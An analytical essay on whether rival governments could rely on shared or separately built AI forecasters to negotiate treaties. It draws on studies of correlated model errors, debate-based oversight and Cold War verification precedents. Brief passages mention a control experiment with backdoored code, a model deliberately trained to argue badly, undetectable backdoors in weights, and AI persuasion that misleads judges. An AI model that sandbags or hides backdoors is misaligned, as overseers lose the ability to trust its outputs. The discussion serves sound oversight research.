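Carl Shulman made the case for comparing separately built forecasters in his interview with 80,000 Hours, using science as an analogy. The world's religions have contradictory creation stories, yet scientists of every religion agree on when the dinosaurs lived and that plate tectonics shaped the Earth. Someone who knows no geology can take this as a sign that the scientists' methods work, because people with reasons to disagree have reached the same result.

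Shulman expects the same of AI. He imagines people from every party and country training models to predict the world accurately, then using interpretability techniques, which read a model's internal activity, to find what each model represents as true. He thinks the models will all give the same answer, and that their agreement will be strong evidence for people who can't check the details. He concedes that others will build deceptive systems and claim to have followed the same method, and that a bystander may be unable to tell. But a government that can train its own model can follow the method itself and compare the results.

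The argument works for geology because we would expect scientists of different religions to err in different directions, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Developers in rival countries also have different motives, but their models learn from much of the same text. If both forecasters make the same mistake, their forecasts will match and neither government will notice the error.

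### How often different models make the same mistake

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Between pairs of models, the errors (forecast minus outcome) had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. All three models leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

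The 0.77 correlation probably overstates the problem. Two perfect forecasters would both give a coin toss 50%, so their errors would be identical every time and have a correlation of 1. Spiro's models were also old and had no news search, so they all lacked information about recent events.

Newer models still share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. The three models, from three companies, were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula used earlier for correlated questions, three such judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

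In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A vote among many models may therefore add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

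Shared web text is one likely cause. Spiro also suggests similar human feedback and architecture, but his study could not separate these causes. He found that the models' errors across five broad subjects resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. This is consistent with the models having learnt human biases from what people wrote, but five subjects are too few to establish it.

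Another possible cause is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers, which can pass on mistakes along with skills. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although no public record links the two. But distillation probably doesn't fully explain the shared mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared models from different developers to limit the effect of distillation and still found that mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

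Similar methods can have the same effect even without shared text. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) studied an ensemble of disease-forecasting models that fell into a few families, with correlations often above 0.95 within a family. Combining them improved accuracy by 34%, whereas combining independent, unbiased models would have improved it by 97%. A's and B's forecasters would probably also use similar methods, since most current systems work in much the same way.

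### What a match between A and B would show

Suppose that each forecaster has a 20% chance of a serious error, such as a blackout forecast that is far too low, and that two forecasters that err do so in the same way. If their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both err is

0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

With an error correlation r of 0.56, both forecasters are wrong about 13% of the time and both are right about 73% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore wrong in 13 cases out of 86, or 15%. B's own forecaster is wrong 20% of the time overall, so A's agreement gives B little extra confidence in it.

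| The forecaster that agrees with B's | Correlation of errors | Chance that both are wrong | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate and independent | 0 | 4% | 6% |
| Equally accurate, errors shared as among Hossain and colleagues' leading models | 0.56 | 13% | 15% |
| Equally accurate, errors shared as among Spiro's models | 0.77 | 16% | 18% |
| Wrong 35% of the time, errors shared as between leading and small open models | 0.07 | 8% | 14% |

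The last row uses another result from Hossain and colleagues. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, which were wrong about a third of the time. On these numbers, agreement from a much weaker model is slightly stronger evidence that a forecast is right than agreement from an equally strong one, though the weaker model would agree less often. If B lags in AI, its forecaster could still be a useful check for A.

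Models built in different countries are not necessarily independent. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the forecasting company Mantic, compares models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Forecasts from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, were close to those from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, while forecasts from Grok 4, an American model, differed more. The best combination of five forecasts the researchers found included Grok but not Kimi. All the models used the same forecasting pipeline, which may account for some of the similarity.

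In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All twenty answered more like American people than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese changed this only slightly. Pan and Xu found that Chinese and American models do differ on subjects that China censors. Agreement between separately built forecasters would therefore be most informative on a question where the two governments would push their developers in opposite directions.

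If A's and B's forecasters both gave the blackout a 20% chance, B could be fairly sure that A had not skewed its own system or misreported the result, since neither would have changed B's forecast. This assumes that B did not build its forecaster on one of A's models, which might have the same hidden flaw. Both forecasts could still be wrong if the systems had used the same false news article or shared a tendency to underestimate AI progress.

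A mismatch is harder to interpret. If A announces 2% and B's system gives 20%, B cannot tell whether the 2% came from A's forecaster or its negotiators. Both States should publish hashes of their forecasts before revealing them, so that neither can copy the other's answer.

### Combining 10% and 25%

Suppose A's system says 10% and B's says 25%. The plain average is 17.5%. Another method averages the log-odds, the logarithms of the odds for and against the event. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3:

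ln(1/9) = −2.20 and ln(1/3) = −1.10, with an average of −1.65

The pooled log-odds of −1.65 correspond to odds of about 0.19 to 1, or a probability of about 16%. That is above the 10% at which the treaty breaks even for A, so A should sign if it accepts the pooled figure.

Aitchison and colleagues explain that averaging helps because the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. Averaging forecasts of 10% and 25% therefore gives a squared error 0.075², or about 0.006, lower than the two systems' average, whether or not the blackout happens. If both systems had forecast 17.5%, there would be no gain. Large groups of models can still forecast well. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes an earlier study in which the median of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from the forecasts of 925 people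 on 31 questions.

Unlike ordinary forecasters, rivals may lie to move the average. If A announced 0.1% when its system said 10%, the log-odds average would drop to 1.8%. The plain average could never fall below 12.5%, half of B's figure, so it protects B better against a false low number. But it gives A little protection against a false high one. If B announced 99%, the plain average would be about 55% and the log-odds average about 77%. Neither State should therefore agree in advance to be bound by a pooled number.

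Averaging can also go wrong when both sides are honest. Suppose both systems would forecast 5% from the common history, but A's separate evidence raises its forecast to 10% and B's unrelated evidence raises its forecast to 25%. A's evidence multiplied the odds by about 2.1 and B's by about 6.3. Someone who had seen both sets of evidence should apply both multipliers, which gives 41%, higher than either forecast. The 16% average is reasonable only if the two systems drew on much the same evidence.

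The States would also need to check whether each forecaster rounds its forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues raise every forecast below 5% to 5%, which protects their scores from a confident mistake but would erase the difference between a 2% and a 4% risk.

### Finding the assumption in dispute

The States could learn more by breaking the blackout question into steps and asking both systems to forecast each step. The numbers in this example are invented.

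| Step | A's system | B's system |
|---|---|---|
| Within two years, an AI agent acting outside its instructions gets into a grid operator's controls | 80% | 80% |
| If it does, it cuts the power | 50% | 52% |
| If it does, the power stays off for more than 24 hours | 25% | 60% |
| All three | 10% | 25% |

The systems give nearly the same probability that an agent will get in and cut the power. If A's system used B's figure for the last step, its forecast would rise to 24%, so nearly all the difference comes from their estimates of how quickly engineers can restore supply. A's estimate may be based on past attacks, after which power came back within hours, while B's may be based on the agent continuing to attack during the repairs. Engineers from both States could discuss repair times, or test them in a joint exercise, without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

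The breakdown is also useful when the totals match. If B's system had given 20%, 80% and 63% for the three steps, it would also have reached 10%, but for different reasons from A's, and the match would have been partly luck. But the list of steps may be incomplete. For example, an agent could trick an employee into switching off the power without entering the control system. So each system should also forecast the whole question directly, and the States should investigate if that forecast is far from the product of the step probabilities.

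Each system should make its first forecast alone. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some groups of small models confidently agreed on false claims after talking to one another. However, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies, and that giving each model different evidence leads to more substantial revisions. A and B could seal their first forecasts, exchange evidence, forecast again and publish both rounds. If the two forecasts converged only after the exchange, the States could look for the document that caused the change.

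### Questioning a stronger model that B does not trust

When A's forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and B's much weaker one gives it 20%, B will find it hard to tell whether A's model is right or A has biased it. Shulman's answer is that checking an argument can be easier than finding it. B's experts, or B's own model, could question A's model while A kept the weights.

They could ask for the steps behind the 2% and for a source for each factual claim, which B would look up itself. They could ask the question in reverse and check that the answers are consistent, or ask what should happen over the next six months if 2% is right. Shulman suggests testing such rules beforehand by giving a strong model an incentive to lie while it follows them and seeing whether a weaker judge catches it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a similar experiment in which GPT-4 wrote programs containing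 backdoors and the researchers tried procedures for keeping them out. Shulman describes the results as imperfect progress. He does not expect questioning to be as good as having a trusted model, though it might be enough for some critical questions.

Researchers have studied this kind of arrangement since 2018, when Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews three sets of experiments from 2023 and 2024. When researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Human judges made many of their errors in consultancies because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

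B would be in a consultancy if it questioned only A's model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. This is discouraging for B because A's model is stronger.

B therefore needs something to argue the other side. B could use its own model, which might lose because it is weaker, or a second copy of A's model instructed to defend 20%. But A could have trained its model to argue badly for high numbers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who compared four ways of supervising a stronger system. Debate did best, but all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

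Recent results favour human judges over AI ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate made the people more accurate, and those who began with low confidence gained most. Its effect on the weaker AI models ranged from significant improvement to decline, and in most settings they made no comparable gain. AI judges also favour models like themselves. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba rated a smaller Alibaba model above a more accurate one from Meta. If B had trained its model partly on answers from A's models, B's model might accept arguments from A's forecaster too readily.

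The way two models argue can affect a weaker judge's accuracy. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models resolved their disagreements step by step instead of arguing for opposite answers. With one pair of models, this improved the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse. If B had to use a weak model as the judge, it could start with the table of steps and have both forecasters work on the last row.

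People may be better judges, but AI can also persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 19,000 text conversations, most about British policy issues, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions. Coaching the debaters with the same AI did not close the gap.

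The number of factual claims in a conversation mattered most, and their accuracy made little difference. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. If B's experts only chatted with A's model, they might be convinced for bad reasons.

The study's conditions differed from a cross-examination in ways that favour B. The persuader had no opponent, and its listeners were members of the public, not specialists with time to check sources. When the researchers held the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. B could therefore limit A's model to a few short claims at a time and check each one before allowing the next. B could also have its experts record their own forecasts before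 the questioning, just after it and some weeks later.

B could also measure how easily its experts are misled. It would choose questions whose answers it knows and its experts do not, have A's model argue for the wrong answer half the time, and count how often the experts accept it. But the debate experiments asked judges to choose between answers, not to estimate a probability. An expert may catch a false claim about how quickly a grid recovers and still be unable to tell whether the right forecast is 2% or 5%.

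## What happened when rival governments shared models, warning data and instruments

As far as is publicly known, rival governments have never relied on the same AI forecaster. But they have bargained over the results of shared computer models, agreed to pool their missile warnings and measured each other's nuclear explosions. Some of these arrangements helped produce treaties, while others broke down over assumptions, taxes or a change of president. The people who built the tools wrote much of the record, so the success stories should be read with some caution.

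### The acid-rain model

In the 1980s, wind carried sulphur from Europe's power stations across borders, including the Iron Curtain, and the resulting acid rain killed fish and forests far from any factory. In 1983 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna, began building RAINS, a computer model of where the pollution came from, where it fell and what it would cost to reduce. Scientific organisations in the East and the West funded IIASA, and the model's builders came from many countries. Hordijk and Amann, who both led the work, think governments would have been suspicious of the results if only Russian or only Swedish researchers had produced them (*How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, 2007).

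RAINS did a long series of simple sums. The sulphur that a country emits from coal, for example, is roughly

coal burnt × sulphur content × (1 − share left in the ash) × (1 − share removed by filters)

In an invented example, a country that burns 10 million tonnes of coal containing 2% sulphur, leaves 5% of the sulphur in the ash and filters out 45% of the rest emits 104,500 tonnes of sulphur. The model then used a table of wind patterns to estimate how much of that fell on each part of Europe. It compared the total in each place with the critical load, the amount of acid that an ecosystem can take each year without long-term damage.

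A government that doubted the model's result could check each step. Countries supplied much of the data, and IIASA's scientists reviewed it with each country. The model ran on a personal computer, according to *Acidification in Europe* by Alcamo, Amann and colleagues. Hordijk and Amann write that after only a few hours of training, officials could use it to answer their own questions within minutes.

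Before the 1994 sulphur protocol, negotiators had intended every country to cut its emissions by 60%. IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* explains that they extensively used the RAINS model's "optimization mode", which looks for the cheapest way to reach an environmental target. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list the options the model compared, including "gap closure", which means reducing the amount of sulphur above the critical load by 60% in each place.

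| Option | Cut in emissions from 1980 | Annual cost (billions of Deutschmarks) | Share of ecosystem area protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' existing plans | 29% | 15 | 78% |
| Same 60% cut for every country | 58% | 34 | 86% |
| 60% gap closure | 59% | 26 | 93% |
| Protocol as signed | 53% | 29 | 90% |
| Best available technology everywhere | 83% | 82 | 97% |

Hordijk and Amann say that negotiators adopted the scenario that protected 93% of the area "with minor alterations". On these figures, the alterations added 3 billion Deutschmarks a year to the cost and reduced the protected area to 90%. The protocol still cost 5 billion a year less than the uniform cut and protected more land. Governments therefore seem to have accepted the model's numbers and then bargained over who should pay. A and B could likewise accept the same blackout forecast and sign a treaty that is worse than the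 best one the forecast supports.

The slides also list reasons that Tuinstra, who studied the negotiations, gave in 1999 for the model's credibility. The negotiators trusted the institutions that did the modelling, the work took place within the treaty's framework, and they compared RAINS with two other models. IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, adds that the treaty's scientific bodies kept policymakers and scientists in regular contact, and that networks of monitoring stations built expertise in each country. A government could therefore compare the model's sulphur estimates with measurements of its own rain.

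Some of the success had other causes. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that governments took their first joint step against acid rain in 1985 without such a model. The Soviet Union had already collapsed when negotiators asked IIASA for its scenarios in 1992, so the 1994 protocol was not a bargain between Cold War enemies. Europe's emissions also fell partly because countries changed energy sources, as Hordijk and Amann's own chart shows.

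RAINS also avoided the hardest part of a shared forecaster's job, which is predicting a future that governments dispute. *Acid Rain*, a book chapter on the project, describes how a policymaker chose a path of future energy use for a country and a strategy for controlling pollution, and the model then calculated the consequences. The paths included governments' official projections, and a country that disliked an assumption about its coal use could enter a different one. A system answering the blackout question would have to predict the disputed future itself.

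### The seabed model and the climate simulator

In the late 1970s, a United Nations conference on the law of the sea had to decide what mining companies should pay for metals from the deep ocean floor. Developing countries wanted large payments, and the United States wanted small ones. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a model of the technology and economics of a seabed mine. Dan Nyhart, who led the team, later wrote in *The Elements of Negotiation Management* (Nyhart and Samarasan, 1987) that the model helped bring consensus.

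In the popular version of the story, as told in LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, a study guide to the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, India demanded a fee, the United States refused, and both changed their positions after reviewing the model. According to the handbook, India proposed a fee of $60 million per site, payable years before a mine earned anything. A company that needed a 15% annual return and paid that fee five years before its first sales would have to earn back about $121 million (60 × 1.15⁵). After seeing the model's results, the Indian delegate accepted that such a fee could stop mining altogether, and the Americans accepted that companies could afford some fee.

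The model came from an American university, so it gained acceptance without a neutral host. *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1981), which examines four such cases, argues that models can help when they appear independent and credible, for example by letting adversaries be "convinced" to leave entrenched positions without "conceding" to their opponents. It also warns that models may be irrelevant where the negotiators' basic values clash. James Sebenius had worked with the American delegation, so, like Nyhart, he was judging a process he had taken part in.

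Agreement among the delegates did not bind the next US government. In March 1981, the Reagan administration announced a review of the whole package. Elliot Richardson, who had led the American delegation from 1977 to 1980, recalls reports of "general dismay and uncertainty" among the other delegates. The United States voted against the convention in 1982, and a 1994 agreement dropped most of the detailed payment terms. Similarly, if A's president accepted a forecast of 20% and lost the next election, the successor could order a new forecast.

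The argument over payments returned when the Seabed Authority, which the convention created, began to write mining rules. The International Seabed Authority (2022) cites an MIT comparison of four economic models from January 2019. DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) reports that the models differed in assumptions such as how quickly a mine would reach full production, what refining would cost and whether to count the manganese. These assumptions affected the results far more than small changes to the royalty rate. Comparing the models at least showed the delegates which assumptions to argue about, as the table of steps did for A's and B's blackout forecasts.

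C-ROADS, a climate simulator, is the closest precedent involving the United States and China. Climate Interactive, an American non-profit, built it with MIT and the company Ventana Systems. Users enter the emissions that each country promises, and the simulator shows the likely effect on global temperature within seconds on a laptop. It imitates the average behaviour of much larger climate models. A panel led by Robert Watson, a former head of the UN's climate science body, reviewed it. The US State Department used C-ROADS around the time of the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, and researchers at Tsinghua University also worked with it.

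There is little evidence that C-ROADS changed either government's position. Its developers wrote most of the published accounts, which show that analysts in both countries used the simulator but not that ministers bargained over its numbers. The simulator also covers the part of climate policy that scientists dispute least, since it adds up countries' emissions pledges and calculates the resulting warming. Users decide who should cut emissions and by how much.

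### The Nile dam studies

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in 2011. Egypt, downstream, gets nearly all its fresh water from the Nile. In 2016, Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan hired two French consultancies, BRL and Artelia, to model how filling and running the dam would affect the downstream countries. All three governments had agreed on the consultancies, and none controlled them.

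The work stalled in November 2017, before the consultants had produced any results. Egypt accepted their opening report, which set out how they would do the studies, but Ethiopia and Sudan did not. The governments disagreed about the baseline, the state of the river against which the consultants would measure the dam's effects. Egypt wanted the baseline to reflect a 1959 treaty that gave it 55.5 billion cubic metres of water a year and Sudan 18.5 billion. Ethiopia had never signed the treaty and would not accept it as a starting point.

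The choice of baseline can determine how much of a water loss is attributed to the dam. Suppose the consultants had found that Egypt would receive 52 billion cubic metres in a dry year while the reservoir filled. That would be 3.5 billion less than its share under the treaty. But if the dry weather alone would have cut Egypt's supply to 53 billion, the dam would account for only 1 billion of the loss.

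A treaty on AI agents has the same problem, because its value depends on what would happen without it. Suppose A and B both accept a forecast that the chance of a blackout would be 4% with the treaty. A assumes that its companies would adopt good safeguards anyway, and estimates an 8% chance without the treaty. B assumes that they would not, and estimates 20%. In the running example, each percentage point is worth $100 million to each State and the treaty costs A $500 million. The treaty is worth $400 million to A on A's baseline, so A should refuse it, but $1.6 billion on B's baseline.

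The consultants never finished the studies. Ethiopia started filling the reservoir in 2020 and opened the dam in September 2025 without a binding agreement with Egypt on how to run it. The baseline was probably not the only obstacle, because construction continued during the talks and Ethiopia lost little from delay.

### Missile warnings and joint threat assessments

In January 1995, Russia's warning system detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like it might be an American missile. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1998 to share information on missile launches, and in June 2000 Clinton and Putin signed an agreement to open a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers were to work there together, and each country would report the time, place and direction of launches that its satellites and radars observed.

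A temporary version of the centre had already worked. Around New Year 2000, when governments feared that old software would mishandle the date and cause false alarms, Russian and American officers watched warning data together at an air force base in Colorado. The permanent centre in Moscow never opened because the two governments could not agree on who would be liable for damage or whether Russia would tax the American equipment. Their later quarrels over missile defence made agreement harder.

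Neither country could have inspected the other's satellites. Each would have seen only processed reports, which it could have checked only against its own sensors. In this respect the centre resembled two separately built forecasters whose owners exchange answers. Its failure suggests that A and B should settle administrative questions such as tax, liability and visas early, since a reluctant government can use a dispute over them as an excuse to delay.

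US and Russian experts outside government agreed on more than their governments did. In May 2009, the EastWest Institute, an American research organisation, published their joint assessment of Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. They judged that Iran was years away from a nuclear warhead it could put on a long-range missile, and that the missile shield the United States planned for Europe would not give dependable protection. Four months later, President Obama cancelled that version of the shield. His administration cited its own intelligence on Iran's missiles, so the joint assessment may have had little influence on the decision.

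In 2011, Harvard's Belfer Center and Moscow's Institute for U.S. and Canadian Studies published a joint assessment of nuclear terrorism. Its contributors, who included former military and intelligence officers from both countries, agreed that the danger was real and described how a group might get a bomb. They did not have to agree on a probability, which rival governments would need from a shared forecasting system. The assessment shows that experts from rival states can write a joint account of a threat from open sources, but neither government had promised to act on it.

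### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified it until 1990. American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Scientists estimated the size of an explosion from the seismic waves it produced, and the rock at the main Soviet test site carried those waves better than the rock at the American test site in Nevada. Without a correction for this difference, a Soviet test within the limit could appear to exceed it.

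In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment to compare their methods of measuring the size of nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists took their instruments to an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists took theirs to the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and scientists use electrical pulses to measure how quickly it shortens, then calculate the size of the explosion from that speed. The Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves from the explosion. Measuring the same explosions both ways let each country see how far to trust the other's method.

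The verification rules that the two governments signed in 1990 allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that December. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control to progress. But relations were already improving. In December 1987 the two countries had signed a treaty banning a whole class of missiles, and better relations also made it possible for their scientists to visit each other's test sites.

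The experiment settled a question with a physical answer, but nobody can measure the probability of a blackout that way. A and B could still copy the experiment's structure by setting each other blind audits of small models. Each government would then learn how often its own methods fail before a real treaty depended on them.

### A box that both sides must trust

Inspectors who want to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets of its design. Engineers have therefore worked on an "information barrier", a sealed instrument that takes the detailed measurement and shows only a green or a red light. The host country has to certify that nothing else can leak out, and the inspector has to authenticate the instrument, which means confirming that nobody has rigged it to always show green.

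These needs conflict, because anyone who has the box alone for long enough could alter it. The host will not let the inspector take it away after it has measured a warhead, and the inspector will not trust a box that the host has kept. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the problem from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. In one joint exercise, Norway played the country with nuclear weapons and Britain played the inspector without them, and the two measured a harmless radioactive source in place of a warhead. These projects produced working prototypes, but no treaty has adopted an information barrier.

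A partial answer is to make many copies of the box. Suppose the host supplies ten, and the inspector picks one at random to use and takes five of the others home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one box, there is a 10% chance that the inspector uses it and a 50% chance that he dismantles it. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspector is certain to dismantle rigged boxes but may still miss a subtle change.

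A and B could choose the computers for their sealed room this way. The method would not help with the weights, because any backdoor would be in every copy of the model, so B would learn no more from taking five copies home than from taking one. Modern proofs of computation have the same limit, since they can show which model ran but not whether it has a backdoor.

Another approach is to use parts too old and simple to hide anything. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University described a radiation-measuring device built around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered early home computers. The chip's makers in the 1970s could not have known that it might be used to inspect warheads. It also has only a few thousand transistors, so experts can examine its circuits under a microscope. The chip could compare two hashes, but it is far too weak to run a language model.

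The Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights dealt with a similar conflict by letting the observed country inspect the visitors' aircraft before a flight or supply its own, as Bucknall and colleagues note. B could likewise bring its own computer to the sealed room and let A examine it first, or use one of A's after examining it. Either way, the party that supplies the computer knows it better than the party that has a few days to inspect it.

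### What acceptance seems to have depended on

These cases are few and come from different decades, so any pattern is only suggestive.

| Case | Who supplied or checked the inputs | Could each side repeat the result? | Who hosted it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAINS | Each government, with IIASA | Yes, on a personal computer | An institute with Eastern and Western funding | Basis of the 1994 protocol |
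| Seabed model | MIT's team | It could study MIT's published description | An American university | Helped delegates agree; a later treaty dropped most of the payment terms |
| C-ROADS | Its developers; users enter the pledges | Yes, on a laptop | An American non-profit | Analysts used it; no clear effect on policy |
| Nile studies | Governments could not agree on the baseline | No results to repeat | Consultants that all three hired | Abandoned |
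| Missile warnings | Each side would report its own data | Partly, with its own sensors | A joint centre in Moscow | Never opened |
| Threat assessments | Experts from both countries | Partly, from open sources | Research institutes | Experts agreed; governments made no commitment |
| Nuclear test measurements | Both sides, with their own instruments | Yes, at both test sites | Each side in turn | Helped to bring a treaty into force |

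Governments' influence over the inputs seems to have mattered more than a neutral host. The seabed model came from one of the rivals, and the nuclear tests took place on each rival's territory in turn. The Nile consultants answered to all three governments and still failed. In the acid-rain talks, governments provided figures they could defend, while the Nile governments could not agree on the starting point.

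The seabed model is an exception, because both sides changed their positions even though MIT chose the inputs. Its delegates could follow the reasoning, since an early fee costs a company more than a late one in any sensible model. In *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, Samarasan (1990) writes that when a computer model is used in a dispute, all the parties must accept its use, understand it at some level and feel that they own the process. He adds that technical experts are no better than politicians at ignoring their own interests. He warns that if the experts settle the model among themselves, the politicians may believe it too readily or ignore it when it does not suit them.

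A large neural network can meet some of these conditions. If B has the weights, it can rerun an official forecast and get the same number, as it could with RAINS. A and B could also jointly approve the corpus and find a host, though Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centres among the projects that governments would have to start early. But nobody can trace how the network gets from its inputs to its answer. In the sulphur formula, 10% more coal means 10% more sulphur. Nobody can say in advance how 10% more reports on grid failures would change a blackout forecast, so B could approve every document and still not understand the result.

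Samarasan suggests a remedy for models that are too complicated for negotiators. They can work with a simple model and check its answers against a detailed one, much as C-ROADS stands in for larger climate models. A and B could use the shared forecaster to help them build such a model of the blackout risk. One simple version assumes that AI agents will get into grid control systems n times in two years, and that each intrusion has a chance q of causing a blackout of more than 24 hours. The chance of at least one blackout is then

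1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that any one intrusion causes the forecast event, is 0.5%, four intrusions give a 2% chance of the event and 40 give 18%. So a disagreement about how often agents will get in could explain most of the gap between a forecast of 2% and one of 20%. Each government could compare the estimated number of intrusions with its own records of attempted attacks, and a minister could redo the calculation on a phone.

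The formula is easy to check because it leaves out so much. It treats the intrusions as independent, but one new generation of AI agents could make all of them more dangerous at once. Nyhart and Samarasan warned that a model can fail by simplifying too much as well as too little. The States should therefore compare the formula's result with the forecaster's direct answer, as they would the result from the table of steps.

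## Who would build, host and update the system, and the state of US-China talks

Even if State A and State B trusted every audit and proof, they could still disagree over who runs the forecaster. They would have to settle at least six practical matters, and most of the options favour one side or the other.

| Decision | One option and whom it favours | Another option and whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
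| Who approves questions | Both States approve each one, which favours the State that would rather have no forecast on a subject | Each State may ask a fixed number without consent, which favours the State that wants to raise an alarm |
| Where the machines stand | In A's territory, which lets A cut B off | In a third country, which protects B but gives the host some influence over both |
| Who holds the weights | A alone, which protects A's lead | Both, which lets B rerun forecasts and ask private questions |
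| Who approves a new version | Both must sign, which favours the State that likes the current forecasts | Any version that passes an agreed test takes over, which favours the State that trains better models |
| Who sees the answers | The two governments only, which favours the State whose case the forecast weakens | Everyone, which favours the State whose case it strengthens |
| What happens if one State leaves | The system shuts down, so the State that needs it less can threaten to leave | The other State carries on, which favours whichever has the machines and staff |

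A quota on questions is probably better than a veto. If A could veto questions, it could keep the blackout off the list. If each state had 50 questions a year, B could ask about the blackout, and A could add its own wording and have the system answer both versions. The states would still need to ban some subjects, such as the chance that either government falls.

A third country looks like the natural host, but US export rules complicate the choice if the United States is State A. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a summary on the news aggregator Head Topics, describes a rule announced on 16 November 2026 that requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. A forecaster in Singapore would therefore need either Washington's permission or an American operator,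 and neither would reassure B. One forecaster needs few chips, so Washington could grant a single licence without much weakening its export controls, but B would want that promise in writing before it agreed to the site.

A's government could also cut B off without the consent of the company that built the model. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a case in which ordinary customers lost access this way. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to it and to the more capable Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

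The States could guard against this by encrypting the stored weights and splitting the key into three parts, held by A, B and the host, so that any two parts unlock the model. If A left, B and the host could keep running it. But A would worry that B and the host might unlock the weights without its knowledge, so it would accept this arrangement only if losing control of the model would do it little harm. Requiring both States' parts would protect A better, but it would also let either State stop the system at any time.

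US-China talks are sometimes suspended. A 1998 agreement set up regular talks between the two countries' militaries on safety at sea and in the air. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, these talks stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024. A shared forecaster that stopped for 20 months would be badly out of date when it restarted. The two governments could require six months' notice of withdrawal and agree that questions already asked would still be scored.

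### Every new version reopens the audit

An old model can use recent news from an updated evidence file, but it may still base its estimates of AI agents' abilities on what they could do when it was trained, which matters for the blackout question. It will probably also forecast less accurately than newer models.

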